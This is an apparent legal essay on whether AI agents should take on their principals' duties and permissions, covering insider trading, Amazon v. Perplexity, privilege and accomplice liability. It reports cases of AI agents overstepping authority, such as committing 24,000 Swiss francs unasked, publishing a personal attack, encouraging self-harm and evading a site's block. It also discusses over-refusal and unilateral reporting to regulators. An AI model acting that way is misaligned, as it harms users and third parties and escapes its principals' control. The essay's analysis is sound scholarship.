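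Courts have long treated machines the same way. Seng and Tan cite a 1933 American case about a coin-operated gas meter and an English case about a ticket machine at a car park entrance. In both cases, the business had made a contract although none of its staff took part. They also quote the official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, which describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it.

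When a principal acts through an AI agent, the principal's legal status still applies to the act. If it is illegal to sell beer to a seventeen-year-old, it is just as illegal to hand the beer to the dog he sends for it. By the same reasoning, a sale of shares through a finance director's AI agent is a sale by a finance director. This is the strongest argument for the extension design, because on the instrument theory the agent has no legal position of its own, and only the director's duties could make the sale unlawful.

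But the theory doesn't show that the agent should refuse. Seng and Tan ask who is bound by a contract and who pays for harm. They argue that software has no judgement of its own, because it will carry out an illegal act for its principal unless someone has programmed it not to. They do suggest, however, that mobile robots may need to halt when they sense a person nearby, because people who use dangerous machines have a duty to guard them. A designer could add a similar stop to software that sells shares, but would need a reason to think the danger justified it.

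The claim that everything done through a machine is the principal's own act is also too broad, even on Seng and Tan's account. It holds for contracts, where the principal is bound by what the machine agrees to. But when a machine injures someone, Seng and Tan would hold the principal liable only for her own carelessness in choosing, testing, operating or monitoring it. If the machine's act were fully hers, her care in choosing it would not matter. The difference is unimportant when the finance director orders the sale, but it matters if she only asks the agent to protect her savings and it comes up with the sale itself.

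Seng and Tan limit the theory to what they call Weak AI, meaning software that cannot solve an arbitrarily wide variety of problems, including new ones. They put AlphaGo in this category, although the Go-playing program surprised commentators in 2016 with a brilliant move that looked like a mistake. Current agents are harder to put there. Kolt describes agents that do the work of skilled software engineers, research markets and arrange travel. In his 2014 essay *Machines Without Principals*, David Vladeck predicted that fully autonomous machines such as driverless cars "will not be tools", though he conceded that it is hard to think of a machine as anything other than some person's agent.

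Greater ability does not by itself refute the theory, because Seng and Tan also base it on legal personhood. They argue that even a conscious machine could not be a legal agent until the law recognised it as a person. Until then, its acts could belong only to a human or a company.

It is still doubtful that all of an AI agent's acts should be attributed to its user. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a newsletter essay, treats an AI model's acts, including crimes it commits on the user's behalf, as an extension of the user's own. It makes an exception for a model that goes wildly beyond its task, for example by kidnapping an airline boss's son when asked to book a flight. A later Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work?*, asks whether users should bear the risk of errors they could not have foreseen, such as those caused by instructions an outsider has hidden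 in what the model reads.

This exception barely weakens the extension design. Kidnapping is a crime for anyone, so an agent can refuse it without a list of its user's duties. But selling shares to protect a user's savings is an ordinary way of doing what she asked, and her status matters in ordinary tasks like this.

### The evasion argument

The other argument for the extension design is that a person must not be able to do through a machine what she may not do herself. A machine that lacks her duty would let her do this, so it should observe the duty too. This argument does not depend on whether software is a tool.

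Ayres and Balkin (2024) come closest in published work to stating the starting point. They write that people should not be able to get "a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent instead of a human one. This is sensible, but it compares the software with a human agent, not with the principal. It implies that the finance director should be no better off with an AI agent than with an assistant. An assistant who knew nothing of the results could innocently place her order, so the evasion argument needs a stronger principle than this. Ayres and Balkin are also writing about liability, not about what the software should refuse to do.

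The stronger principle does not hold for every duty. Suppose a man who has lost his driving licence asks a driverless taxi to take him to work. Driving there himself would be an offence, so a taxi that applied the extension procedure literally would refuse to carry him. Yet nobody objects if he takes a taxi with a human driver, because the ban is meant to keep him from driving, and he isn't driving. Insider-trading law, by contrast, is meant to stop the finance director from selling her shares to people who don't know what she knows, and it makes no difference to them who places the order. The principle should therefore be that a person must not use a machine to bring about what her duty is meant to prevent. This version forbids the share sale and allows the taxi ride, but it requires the agent to work out the purpose of each duty.

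The words "must not be able to" are also ambiguous. If they mean that the law must not permit her to sell through a machine, that requirement is already met, because she is liable if she does. The argument works only if they mean that something must stop her, and we don't usually require telephone lines or cars to stop people from using them unlawfully.

A machine without the duty also doesn't always give the principal an opportunity that she lacked. The finance director could open her broker's app and sell the shares in a minute, so an agent that refuses only delays her by that minute. The prison warden in O'Keefe and colleagues' example, however, had to forge a doctor's note because the pharmacist might have refused if he had known the truth. If software dispensed the medicine on her orders, she wouldn't need the note. O'Keefe and colleagues make the same point about coups. An aspiring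 dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse to help, and loyal AI agents would remove that obstacle. The evasion argument is therefore most persuasive where an AI agent replaces people whose cooperation the principal used to need.

Even then, the agent could prevent evasion without refusing. Many listed companies require senior staff to get approval from the legal department before trading in the company's shares. The finance director's agent could send her order to that department and wait for an answer. That would protect the investors nearly as well as refusing would, and a lawyer would decide whether the results were important enough to bar the trade.

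### Why not leave it to the principal's liability?

One objection is that the principal already has a strong reason not to evade her duty, since she will be punished if she does. O'Keefe and colleagues report that some participants in the Cambridge workshop thought liability rules adapted from respondeat superior or corporate law could give private users of AI agents adequate incentives. If so, building the duty into the agent as well would add a burden for little benefit.

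Liability deters people only if they expect to pay. Suppose the finance director's shares are worth $1 million today and will be worth $700,000 once the results are out. If she sells now and regulators catch her, a court can make her give up the $300,000 she saved and pay a penalty of up to three times that amount, for a total of up to $1.2 million. Even with the maximum penalty, she would expect to come out ahead financially if she thinks her chance of being caught is below one in four. She also risks prison, which should deter most people in her position, and the sale would be hard to hide because officers of US listed companies generally have to report their trades publicly within two business days. But prosecutors would still have to prove what she knew, and that would be harder if the agent had deleted its record of its conversation with her.

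The threat of damages does not deter a principal that has no money to pay them. Suppose a furniture maker has promised one shop not to sell its best chair to any other shop in town. The maker is about to go bankrupt and tells its AI agent to offer the chair to a rival shop. The first shop can sue, but it will probably recover very little. A clerk who sent the offer would normally owe the shop nothing, because the promise was his employer's. An agent built on the extension design refuses to send the offer, which protects the shop where the maker's liability and a clerk's duties would not.

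Insurance can weaken deterrence for solvent companies too, though it cannot protect the finance director from prison. Sceptics at the workshop pointed out that companies insure themselves against claims, so liability makes them more careful only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. In cybersecurity, which arguably resembles AI in this respect, insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much.

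O'Keefe and colleagues rely most on a reply about immunity. In their example, a prisoner whose medicine was withheld by a human warden could sue the warden under a federal civil-rights statute, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden withheld the medicine, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The software is not a "person" under the statute, and the medical staff would have done nothing wrong, because the AI warden deceived them. The state itself would be immune, and with no official held liable, it would have no damages to cover. Few participants at the workshop disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

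The prison case shows that liability can fail completely, but it supports the extension design less strongly than the case of the bankrupt furniture maker does. A human running the prison for the state would have a duty to provide the medicine, so a designer could require the AI warden to provide it without requiring agents in general to take on their principals' duties. In the furniture maker's case, only the principal has the duty, and only the agent's refusal protects the shop.

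### Duties to act

So far the agent has only had to refuse. But the finance director and her company also have duties to act, and an agent that held all its principal's duties would have to carry those out too.

Suppose a frontier AI developer asks an agent to draft a press release about its new office. While looking for a photograph of the building, the agent finds a memo about a critical safety incident that the company discovered twenty days ago. There is no sign that anyone has reported the incident, though SB 53 required the company to do so within fifteen days. If the company's duty is also the agent's, the agent should stop writing and file the report.

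It would be a mistake for the agent to report the incident to the regulator itself. The company's lawyers may have concluded that the statute doesn't cover the incident, or someone may have already reported it without leaving a copy in that folder. The agent has no authority to speak to the regulator and may get the facts wrong. If the company has two hundred agents at work that day and ten of them find the memo, the state could receive ten different reports. The same reasoning would also apply beyond safety incidents, so the agent would have to deal with the overdue tax return and the expired fire certificate before working on the press release.

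O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this problem because their law-following agent only has to refuse illegal actions, and continuing to draft its press release is not illegal. Kolt defines legal alignment more widely, as designing AI systems to "operate in accordance with legal rules, principles, and methods". This definition could include duties to act, so someone has to decide which of those duties an agent should perform.

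The simplest limit is to have the agent observe prohibitions only. It would refuse to write that the company has had no safety incidents this year, because the company may not publish that falsehood, but it would leave reporting the incidents to others. This works for the press release but badly for the agent that handles a bank's loan applications, which could let the thirty-day deadline for replying pass without breaking its own rules. It might even obey a manager who told it to stop sending rejections, because staying silent is not an act it could refuse.

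A better limit is for the agent to perform only those duties that fall within its assigned task. Similarly, in agency law, an agent's authority under section 2.02 of the Restatement includes acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Writing to unsuccessful applicants is part of dealing with their applications, so the bank's agent should do it without a separate instruction. An agent asked to write about an office need not report safety incidents, because reporting them is not part of that task.

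This limit is open to abuse because the principal decides what the task is. The bank's manager could say that the agent's job is only to assess applications, not to send letters. If another member of staff sends the letters, that is a normal division of work. If nobody does, the manager has given the same unlawful order in different words. The agent should then tell the bank that it cannot keep closing files unless somebody writes to the applicants. A principal might still get such an order carried out by splitting the job between several agents, each of which sees only its own part.

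When a principal's legal duty falls outside the agent's task, the agent can warn the principal without acting on the duty itself. The agent drafting the press release could finish it and add a note that it had found a memo about an incident, that the deadline for reporting seemed to have passed, and that it had not contacted anyone. The note burdens the company very little, and the lawyers can ignore it if they have already dealt with the matter. A human agent would often have to do the same. Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires agents to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that they have reason to know the principal would want.

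A warning also makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody knew. Some principals will dislike that and tell their agents not to mention such discoveries. The agent could reasonably agree not to mention expired fire certificates in every document it drafts, but a designer should hesitate to let a principal switch off warnings about serious dangers. Warnings do no good if the person who receives them is hiding the incident. Sending the warning to someone else in the company might solve that problem, but sending it to the state would bring back most of the difficulties of filing the report.

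These limits work best together. The agent refuses acts that the law forbids its principal to do, performs only the duties that belong to its task, and warns the principal about other duties it happens to notice. It is then an extension of its principal mainly in what it refuses, because what it does depends more on its task than on whom it works for.

### When principals have different duties

The extension procedure assumes that the agent has one principal. O'Keefe and colleagues report that some participants at the workshop thought this unrealistic, because AI agents work within a network of relationships that can conflict. These participants suggested giving an agent fiduciary duties to a wide range of people, perhaps even the general public, and having it balance them. That might handle conflicts of interest, but it would not settle what the agent should do when an action is lawful for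 one principal but not for another.

Suppose twenty salespeople share an agent, and one of them has promised her former employer not to approach its customers for a year. If the agent refuses whatever would be unlawful for any of the twenty, none of them can use it to write to those customers, although only one made the promise. Under this rule, the more people share an agent, the more it will refuse.

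It is better for the agent to apply the duties of the person whose instruction it is carrying out. Seng and Tan's analysis of eBay suggests how. They argue that an online auction involves separate pieces of software for the seller, the bidder and eBay, and that each is the instrument of the party it serves. In the same way, the agent could treat each salesperson's request as a separate job with its own list of duties. The saleswoman could still ask a colleague to send her message, but if the agent had seen her ask him, it should treat the message as hers.

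An agent shared by two people can also let what it learns from one affect its work for the other. Suppose the finance director and her husband use the same agent, and he asks it to sell some company shares he bought years ago. He knows nothing about the results, so he could legally sell the shares himself. But the agent has read the draft in his wife's mailbox, and under the procedure it must take into account what it knows. It therefore refuses, and he may guess from the refusal that the news is bad. The agent would then have revealed inside information by trying to obey the law. It would be safer to deny the agent access to her mail when it works for him, so that it could place his order without knowing the results either.

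Separating jobs cannot resolve every conflict. For example, a laboratory and its safety auditor might jointly instruct an agent to write up an inspection when the laboratory has promised a customer to keep certain test results secret and the auditor has a duty to disclose them. An agent that took on both duties would breach one whatever it wrote. The law often determines which duty prevails, as when a statute overrides a promise of confidentiality. Where it doesn't, the agent can only leave the results out of its draft and tell the laboratory and the auditor why.

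### The cost of refusing too often

An agent that observes its principal's duties as well as those that bind everyone has more reasons to refuse, and so more chances to refuse wrongly. O'Keefe and colleagues report that developers already have to keep their systems from refusing so often that they become less useful without becoming safer. A wrong refusal could also endanger people, such as soldiers relying on a weapon that refuses to fire at a lawful target.

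Correct refusals can also do harm. The workshop report notes that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, and cites a speed camera that Zurich removed after it issued millions in fines. Automatic compliance could also give force to rules that officials rarely enforce and legislators never meant anyone to apply so strictly. Many status-based duties are like this. Few people have read the terms of every website they use, or remember each clause of an employment contract they signed years ago. An agent that read them all and refused every act they prohibited would hold its principal to promises that the other side may have forgotten.

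An agent can also be wrong to refuse an act that would breach its principal's contract. Suppose the furniture maker is doing well and wants to sell the chair to the rival shop because the first shop has hardly ordered any. The maker may reasonably decide to break its promise and pay compensation, and the first shop might even prefer the money. An agent that refused to send the offer would be enforcing the promise more strictly than most courts, which usually award damages rather than order the maker to keep its word. For ordinary contracts, the agent should normally point out the promise and let its principal decide, and refuse only when there is good reason to think the other side will never get its compensation.

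The finance director's case is easier. If the agent wrongly refuses, because a lawyer would have said the results were too ordinary to matter, she has to wait nine days or place the order herself. If it wrongly sells, the investors who bought her shares lose money, and she may go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law-following agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may be illegal, but this agent has little reason to take that risk when waiting would do her little harm. The agent can tell her why it won't place the order, offer to ask the company's lawyer, and have the sale ready for the day after the results come out.

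## Whether a principal's permissions pass to the AI agent with its duties

An AI agent built on the extension design refuses to sell the finance director's shares because it takes on the duties that come with her position. But a position usually brings permissions as well as duties. A doctor's licence requires her to meet the medical standard of care and also lets her prescribe drugs. A designer who gives an agent its principal's duties has to decide whether to give it the principal's permissions too.

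A permission, such as a licence, makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful. An exemption frees someone from a rule that binds others. An immunity only prevents a court from holding someone liable for an act, which remains unlawful. An agent therefore needs to know its principal's permissions and exemptions to decide what to refuse, but it should refuse the same acts whether or not its principal is immune.

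### The symmetry argument

Under an old legal maxim, whoever bears a burden should also have the benefit that goes with it. On this view, an agent that must behave like a doctor should be allowed to do what a doctor may do. Software loses nothing if we deny it a benefit, so any unfairness is to the principal, whose agent has a doctor's duties without a doctor's permissions.

The argument is stronger when it rests on consistency. If a sale through the finance director's agent is her own sale, then a purchase through a customer's agent should be the customer's own purchase. Anyone who relies on the instrument theory, which treats software as its user's tool, can't easily attribute an act to the principal when the law forbids it but to someone else when the law allows it. The evasion argument doesn't require this consistency, because it concerns only a person's duties and leaves open what else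 she may use a machine to do.

The usual reply is that duties and permissions serve different purposes, so a designer can give an agent the duties without the permissions. Duties protect other people, who need that protection no matter who acts, while a permission often depends on something about its holder, such as her training, that her agent may lack. If this reply is right, a permission should pass to an agent only where the reason for granting it still applies when the agent acts.

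### Entering a shop with the customer's permission

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in court since November 2025 over whether a user's permission is enough to let a shopping agent enter her Amazon account. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can find a product on Amazon and buy it for the user.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon shortly before it sued Perplexity, Kaba (2025) complained that Comet passed itself off as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves. Kaba also wrote that when Amazon blocked Comet's assistant in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours. Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts without authorisation, which would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

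Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had its users' consent to use their Facebook accounts, but Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the company needed permission from both the users and Facebook. The judges compared it to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which can turn him away despite his friend's permission.

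SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. Judge Maxine Chesney rejected this argument in March 2026. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found Amazon had not authorised the access, even if the user had, and ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit paused her order while it considered an appeal. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity the key, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

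On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Its central point was that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person who enters Amazon's computers is the user (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary customers who used the assistant (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user?*, 2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

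The ruling supports the symmetry argument only narrowly. The court decided that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking statutes, not that every user's permission covers her agent. The ruling also depended on how Perplexity had built Comet. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the browser and send back instructions. A court might decide differently if the assistant ran on Perplexity's servers and contacted Amazon from there, even though the customer would notice no change.

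Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that the location of the software is a poor test, because AI companies increasingly run agents on their own servers. He would ask whom the agent is acting for. He argues that courts should presume that a company whose agent follows a user's directions has her authorisation, unless the company uses the visit for its own ends. If she asks for printer ink, for example, the agent could look through her past orders to find the right cartridge, but the company could not copy those orders to learn what to advertise to her. The agent's permission is therefore narrower than the user's, since she may look through her orders for any reason.

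Amazon can still set conditions on its customers' permission. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling did not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's terms on agents are addressed to the customers who deploy the agents, not to companies like Perplexity. On 21 September, just after blocking Meta's assistant Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

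These terms show a gap in the extension procedure. A customer who buys printer ink herself can't breach a term about AI agents, so an agent that imagined her doing the shopping would conclude that it could shop without identifying itself. It should consider whether she may shop through an agent, and on what conditions. In Amazon's case, it should identify itself even if Amazon then blocks it. Anyone who relies on the customer's permission to enter has to accept the conditions attached to it, and to that extent the permission does come with the duty.

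### An exemption that removes duties

The extension design usually adds to the limits on an agent, but in debt collection it can loosen them. The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 generally forbids debt collectors to call consumers before eight in the morning or after nine at night. They must also stop contacting most debtors who ask them to in writing. The Act mainly covers people who regularly collect debts owed to someone else, and it exempts a creditor's own employees when they collect in the creditor's name.

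Suppose a patient owes his dentist $900. If the dentist's receptionist calls him at 9:30 p.m., she doesn't break the Act, but a collection agency that made the same call probably would. If the dentist instead gives the job to an AI agent built on the extension design, the agent checks what the dentist could lawfully do. The Act doesn't stop her from calling, because she is the creditor. An agent built on the independent-helper design gets no clear answer, because its imagined helper could be either the receptionist or someone at the agency.

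When Congress was considering the Act, a Senate committee explained the difference by saying that creditors generally want to keep their customers' goodwill, while outside collectors are unlikely to deal with the debtor again. That reasoning partly applies to the dentist's agent, since patients who resent its calls may find another dentist. It applies less if the agent makes six hundred calls a night and nobody at the practice reads the complaints.

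A designer could have the agent take on the dentist's duties but not her exemption. The agent would then call only during the hours allowed to outside collectors, which would inconvenience her little. But the Act also requires collectors to identify themselves as debt collectors. If the agent did that, the patient might wrongly think the dentist had sent his account to an agency. So the designer could not just ignore the exemption, and would have to choose which of the collectors' rules made sense for the agent.

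The exemption is also easy to lose. The Act treats a creditor as a debt collector if it uses another name that suggests someone else is collecting, so the dentist could lose her exemption if her agent called itself "Northgate Recoveries". If a software company ran the calls as a service for hundreds of dentists, the company might be a debt collector, even if patients heard the same voice. California has its own statute, which covers creditors who regularly collect their own debts, so whether the agent counted as the dentist or as her helper would matter less there.

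The dentist's case supports the view that duties and advantages can be separated. But it also shows that separating them is difficult, because removing an exemption adds duties the principal never had, some of which may not suit the agent.

### Licences that do not cover assistants

A doctor with the right registration may prescribe morphine, but her secretary may not. Federal drug rules let a secretary or other agent prepare the prescription for the doctor to sign, and they hold the doctor responsible if the prescription does not meet the legal requirements. An AI agent could likewise fill in the form, check the dose and warn her about the patient's other medicines, but it could not sign the prescription, even though she lawfully could.

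Some laws let a doctor delegate more. In Texas, a physician may delegate a medical act to a qualified, properly trained and supervised person if sound medical judgement allows it, but the physician remains responsible for the act. That person may act because the state has a rule about delegation, not because the physician's licence covers her staff. Similarly, under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may have a paralegal draft a contract if the lawyer supervises the work and takes responsibility for it, but a paralegal who advised clients alone could be practising law without a licence.

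Duties pass to assistants more easily than permissions do. Federal law can punish a clinic's employee who discloses a patient's records without authorisation, even if she has no medical training, but her duty to keep the records secret does not entitle her to prescribe morphine. The patient needs everyone who handles his file to keep it confidential, but he needs a trained person to decide what drugs he should take. Licensing is therefore the best evidence that an agent can be designed to observe its principal's duties without having the principal's permissions.

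There is reason to consider licensing an AI agent, but not to let it use a doctor's licence, if it could know more medicine than most doctors, as a defender of the symmetry argument might argue. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would have let AI systems prescribe drugs if the Food and Drug Administration had cleared them and the state had authorised them. The permission would have depended on regulators' assessment of the system, not on who its principal was.

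A licence also gives the authorities someone to discipline. A state board can suspend a careless doctor, who may lose her income, but it can't penalize an AI agent this way. Until a legislature decides otherwise, an agent should therefore pass any decision that requires a licence back to its principal, unless the law lets the principal delegate it to software.

### Privilege for a lawyer's helpers

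Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence if they were made to get legal advice. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit had to decide whether the privilege also covered what a client told a lawyer's helper. Kovel, an accountant employed by a tax law firm, refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt.

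Judge Friendly set aside the judgment and sent the case back. He compared the accountant to an interpreter who helps a lawyer understand a client who speaks a foreign language. The privilege can cover what the client tells the accountant in confidence so that the lawyer can advise him, but not if the client only wants the accountant's own advice. So the protection extends to helpers only for work that serves the purpose of the privilege.

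In February 2026 two federal courts decided whether related protections applied to material made with AI tools. In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive charged with fraud had used Anthropic's Claude to work on his defence and later gave the resulting documents to his lawyers. Judge Rakoff held that prosecutors could use the documents because Claude is not a lawyer, the executive had little reason to expect confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy, and his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that if they had, Claude might arguably have worked like the professional helpers *Kovel* covers.

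In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman was representing herself in a Michigan lawsuit, and the other side wanted the material she had produced with ChatGPT. A magistrate judge refused to make her hand it over, relying on a separate rule that protects documents prepared for litigation. She could lose that protection by disclosing the material to her opponent, but using ChatGPT did not count as doing so, because AI programs are "tools, not persons". This reasoning was similar to the Ninth Circuit's later reasoning in Perplexity's case, and here too it let the user keep an advantage while using AI.

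Privilege is a harder case for the view that an agent should get only the duties. Suppose a law firm's AI agent interviews new clients, and its designer has given it a lawyer's duty to keep their secrets. A client tells the agent where he has hidden some money. The agent refuses to tell anyone, but if the conversation isn't privileged, a prosecutor could get a court to order the firm to produce the transcript. The client would have been safer talking to a human paralegal. The lawyer's duty and the client's privilege both exist largely to let clients speak freely, so the reply that duties and advantages serve different purposes is weak here.

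Only courts and legislatures can create a privilege, so an agent's designer can't provide one. But the agent can warn a client, before he says anything he might regret, that the conversation may not be privileged. The firm can also make privilege more likely by having a lawyer direct the interview and by using a service that promises confidentiality. Neither step guarantees that a court would treat the agent like the accountant in *Kovel*.

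### Immunity for private people who work for government

*Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) began when the city of Rialto, California, suspected that Delia, a firefighter on sick leave, was doing building work at home. The city hired Filarsky, a private lawyer, to question him. Delia said he had bought some insulation but hadn't installed it. At Filarsky's suggestion, the fire chief ordered Delia to bring the rolls out of his house to prove it. Delia sued the officials and Filarsky, claiming that this was an unconstitutional search.

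The officials had qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violate a clearly established right. The Ninth Circuit denied it to Filarsky because he wasn't a city employee. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Roberts observed that in 1871, when Congress passed the civil-rights statute Delia sued under, private people did much of the government's work, and the law did not deny them immunity because they were private. Without immunity, he wrote, they could be left "holding the bag" when they worked alongside officials who were immune. The risk of a lawsuit might also make them too timid or discourage good candidates from working for the government.

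The symmetry argument is most persuasive here, because Filarsky was a person and the firefighter's suit could have bankrupted him. But courts do not always accept the argument. The Supreme Court refused immunity to the guards at a privately run prison, reasoning that competition would push the company to keep its guards from being too timid and that the company could offer higher pay to attract good staff.

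Roberts's reasons apply even less to an AI agent, which has no savings to protect and doesn't need persuading to take a government job. But the Constitution's limits already bind some private people who act for the state, such as the contract doctor in a North Carolina prison, because prisoners need medical care whoever provides it. A designer can therefore have an AI agent that works for the government observe those limits without first deciding whether it is immune. The contractor's engineer who operates the agent can be sued, though, and he might claim the same protection as Filarsky. If a court gives it to him, the person the agent harms may have nobody to recover damages from, which makes it more important that the agent refuse to violate those limits.

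## The AI agent as an independent helper

An agent built on the independent-helper design refuses an instruction only if the law would forbid an ordinary human helper in its place, without the principal's status, to carry it out. This imagined helper works for the principal, so a court order against her binds him once he has notice of it. He knows whatever the agent knows, but he doesn't hold the principal's office or licence and isn't a party to her contracts.

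Suppose the furniture maker has promised one shop not to sell its best chair elsewhere, but tells such an agent to offer the chair to a rival shop. The agent sends the offer, because a clerk could lawfully send it. If the maker tells the agent to describe a veneered chair as solid oak, the agent refuses, because a clerk, like the maker, may not cheat customers.

### The rule about lawful instructions

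The closest existing model for this design is section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which requires a human agent to "comply with all lawful instructions" about what he does for the principal, and to act only within his actual authority.

An AI agent can exceed its authority without breaching any duty that comes with its principal's status. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on tort liability for AI agents, describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A human assistant who did that would have breached section 8.09, so an independent-helper agent should have asked Heyneman before committing his money.

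The word "lawful" is harder to apply, because an order can be unlawful to give but lawful to carry out. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an explanation of the rule under which an agent may decline an order that could get him punished or that the principal had no legal right to give. A finance director has no right to order the sale of her shares while she knows the bad results, so her assistant may refuse, even if he would commit no offence by selling. A human helper must therefore carry out some orders, must refuse others, and may choose whether to carry out the rest.

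People who work for the state are in a similar position. O'Keefe and colleagues note that soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, while civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear. A civil servant can follow her conscience in deciding whether to refuse, but a designer has to decide in advance when an AI agent will refuse.

Under the independent-helper design as defined, the agent carries out orders that a human helper may refuse but doesn't have to. A designer could have the agent refuse them all instead. But the agent would then have to apply the principal's own duties to find out which orders the principal had no right to give, and that is more or less the extension design. It seems better for the agent to mention the problem and go ahead if the principal confirms the order. The furniture maker may have forgotten its promise to the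 first shop and be glad of the reminder.

O'Keefe and colleagues note that courts won't enforce an agent's promise to do something unlawful, and that an agent can't escape liability by saying he was following orders. They infer that agency law assumes agents have an independent obligation to obey the law. This fits the independent-helper design well, since a human agent keeps his own legal duties on the job and does not usually take on his employer's.

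### The case for an ordinary helper

The best argument for the design is that it treats AI agents the way the law already treats employees. A finance director who hires an assistant can expect that he will refuse to forge a signature but will not audit her private investments. If her AI agent has the same limits, she neither gains nor loses by replacing the assistant with it. The design also answers O'Keefe and colleagues' complaint that AI agents without legal duties would be held to a lower standard than human agents in the same role.

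An independent helper also needs fewer facts about its principal, because it mostly needs to understand the task. An agent that observes all its principal's duties has to find out about her job, her licences, her old employment contracts and any court orders against her. A developer with millions of users can't check such things, and many users would dislike software that kept a file on their legal obligations.

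The design also leaves status-based duties with the people who accepted them. The finance director is paid partly to bear hers, and she may know things that her agent doesn't, such as a lawyer's advice that the results are too ordinary to affect the share price. Because everyone knows that the agent doesn't check her special duties, she can't take its obedience as a sign that the sale is legal. An agent that claimed to check them might give her false confidence whenever it missed one.

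Finally, the design suits the view that a few foundational laws matter most. O'Keefe and colleagues include the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law among these, and both consist largely of general duties. Status is important in only one of the four cases that Yao's paper discusses, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge faulted them for abandoning their role as gatekeepers. The other three are the Davos sponsorship, a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself. Yao chose the cases to illustrate a theory of liability, so they are only weak evidence of how often status matters.

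O'Keefe and colleagues' list also includes constitutional law, which mainly restrains governments. But constitutional limits often bind the people who do a government's work, so this is less of a problem than it seems. For example, an ordinary helper in a prison, like the warden, may not deliberately withhold a prisoner's medicine.

### Helping with a crime one could not commit alone

The general law already forbids knowingly helping someone commit a crime, even if the helper could never have committed that crime himself. So the objection that such an agent would help people breach their special duties is mostly wrong where the breach is a crime.

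The US Supreme Court established this for bank officers in the 1890s. A federal statute made it a crime for a national bank's president, director, cashier, teller, clerk or agent to misapply its money. It also covered "every person" who helped them with the same intent. Prosecutors accused Theodore Haughey, president of the Indianapolis National Bank, of paying cheques drawn by the Indianapolis Cabinet Company, which was insolvent and had no money in its account. They charged Francis Coffin, Percival Coffin and Albert Reed with helping him.

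In *Coffin v. U.S.* (1895), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Coffins' argument that they had committed no offence because the indictment did not describe them as officers of the bank. Justice White reasoned that "every person" was plainly broader than the list of bank officers, and that on the Coffins' reading an outsider who helped an officer would "go unwhipped of justice". The Court nevertheless reversed the convictions because the trial judge had refused to tell the jury about the presumption of innocence.

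At the second trial the jury acquitted Percival but convicted Francis, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. Francis then argued that a helper must share some common interest with the bank officer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Coffin v. United States*, decided in 1896, held that it was enough for both men to intend to defraud the bank, whoever profited. On White's reasoning, a helper's lack of a personal stake is no excuse, which matters for software because it has nothing to gain from its principal's crimes.

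Many criminal codes now apply the rule to offences generally. Under section 2.06(5) of the Model Penal Code, someone legally incapable of committing an offence may still be guilty of it through another person's conduct, unless that would defeat the purpose of excluding him. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Liability for conduct of another; complicity* rules out the defence that only a particular class of persons can commit the offence, as does the New York provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Criminal liability for conduct of another; no defense*. In Pennsylvania, a court can convict the helper even if the main offender has immunity or has not been prosecuted. An AI agent modelled on such a helper therefore does not need to predict whether its principal will ever be charged.

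The rule does not cover everyone who makes an offence possible. In the 1896 case, Coffin's lawyers relied on a Connecticut decision that a man who buys liquor from an unlicensed seller is not the seller's accomplice, because he approaches the crime "from the other side". White thought this decision did not help someone who had assisted a bank officer, but the distinction is sound. The Model Penal Code likewise exempts victims and people whose conduct is "inevitably incident" to the offence. An AI agent that buys the finance director's shares for an investor is not helping her to commit insider trading, although she couldn't sell without a buyer.

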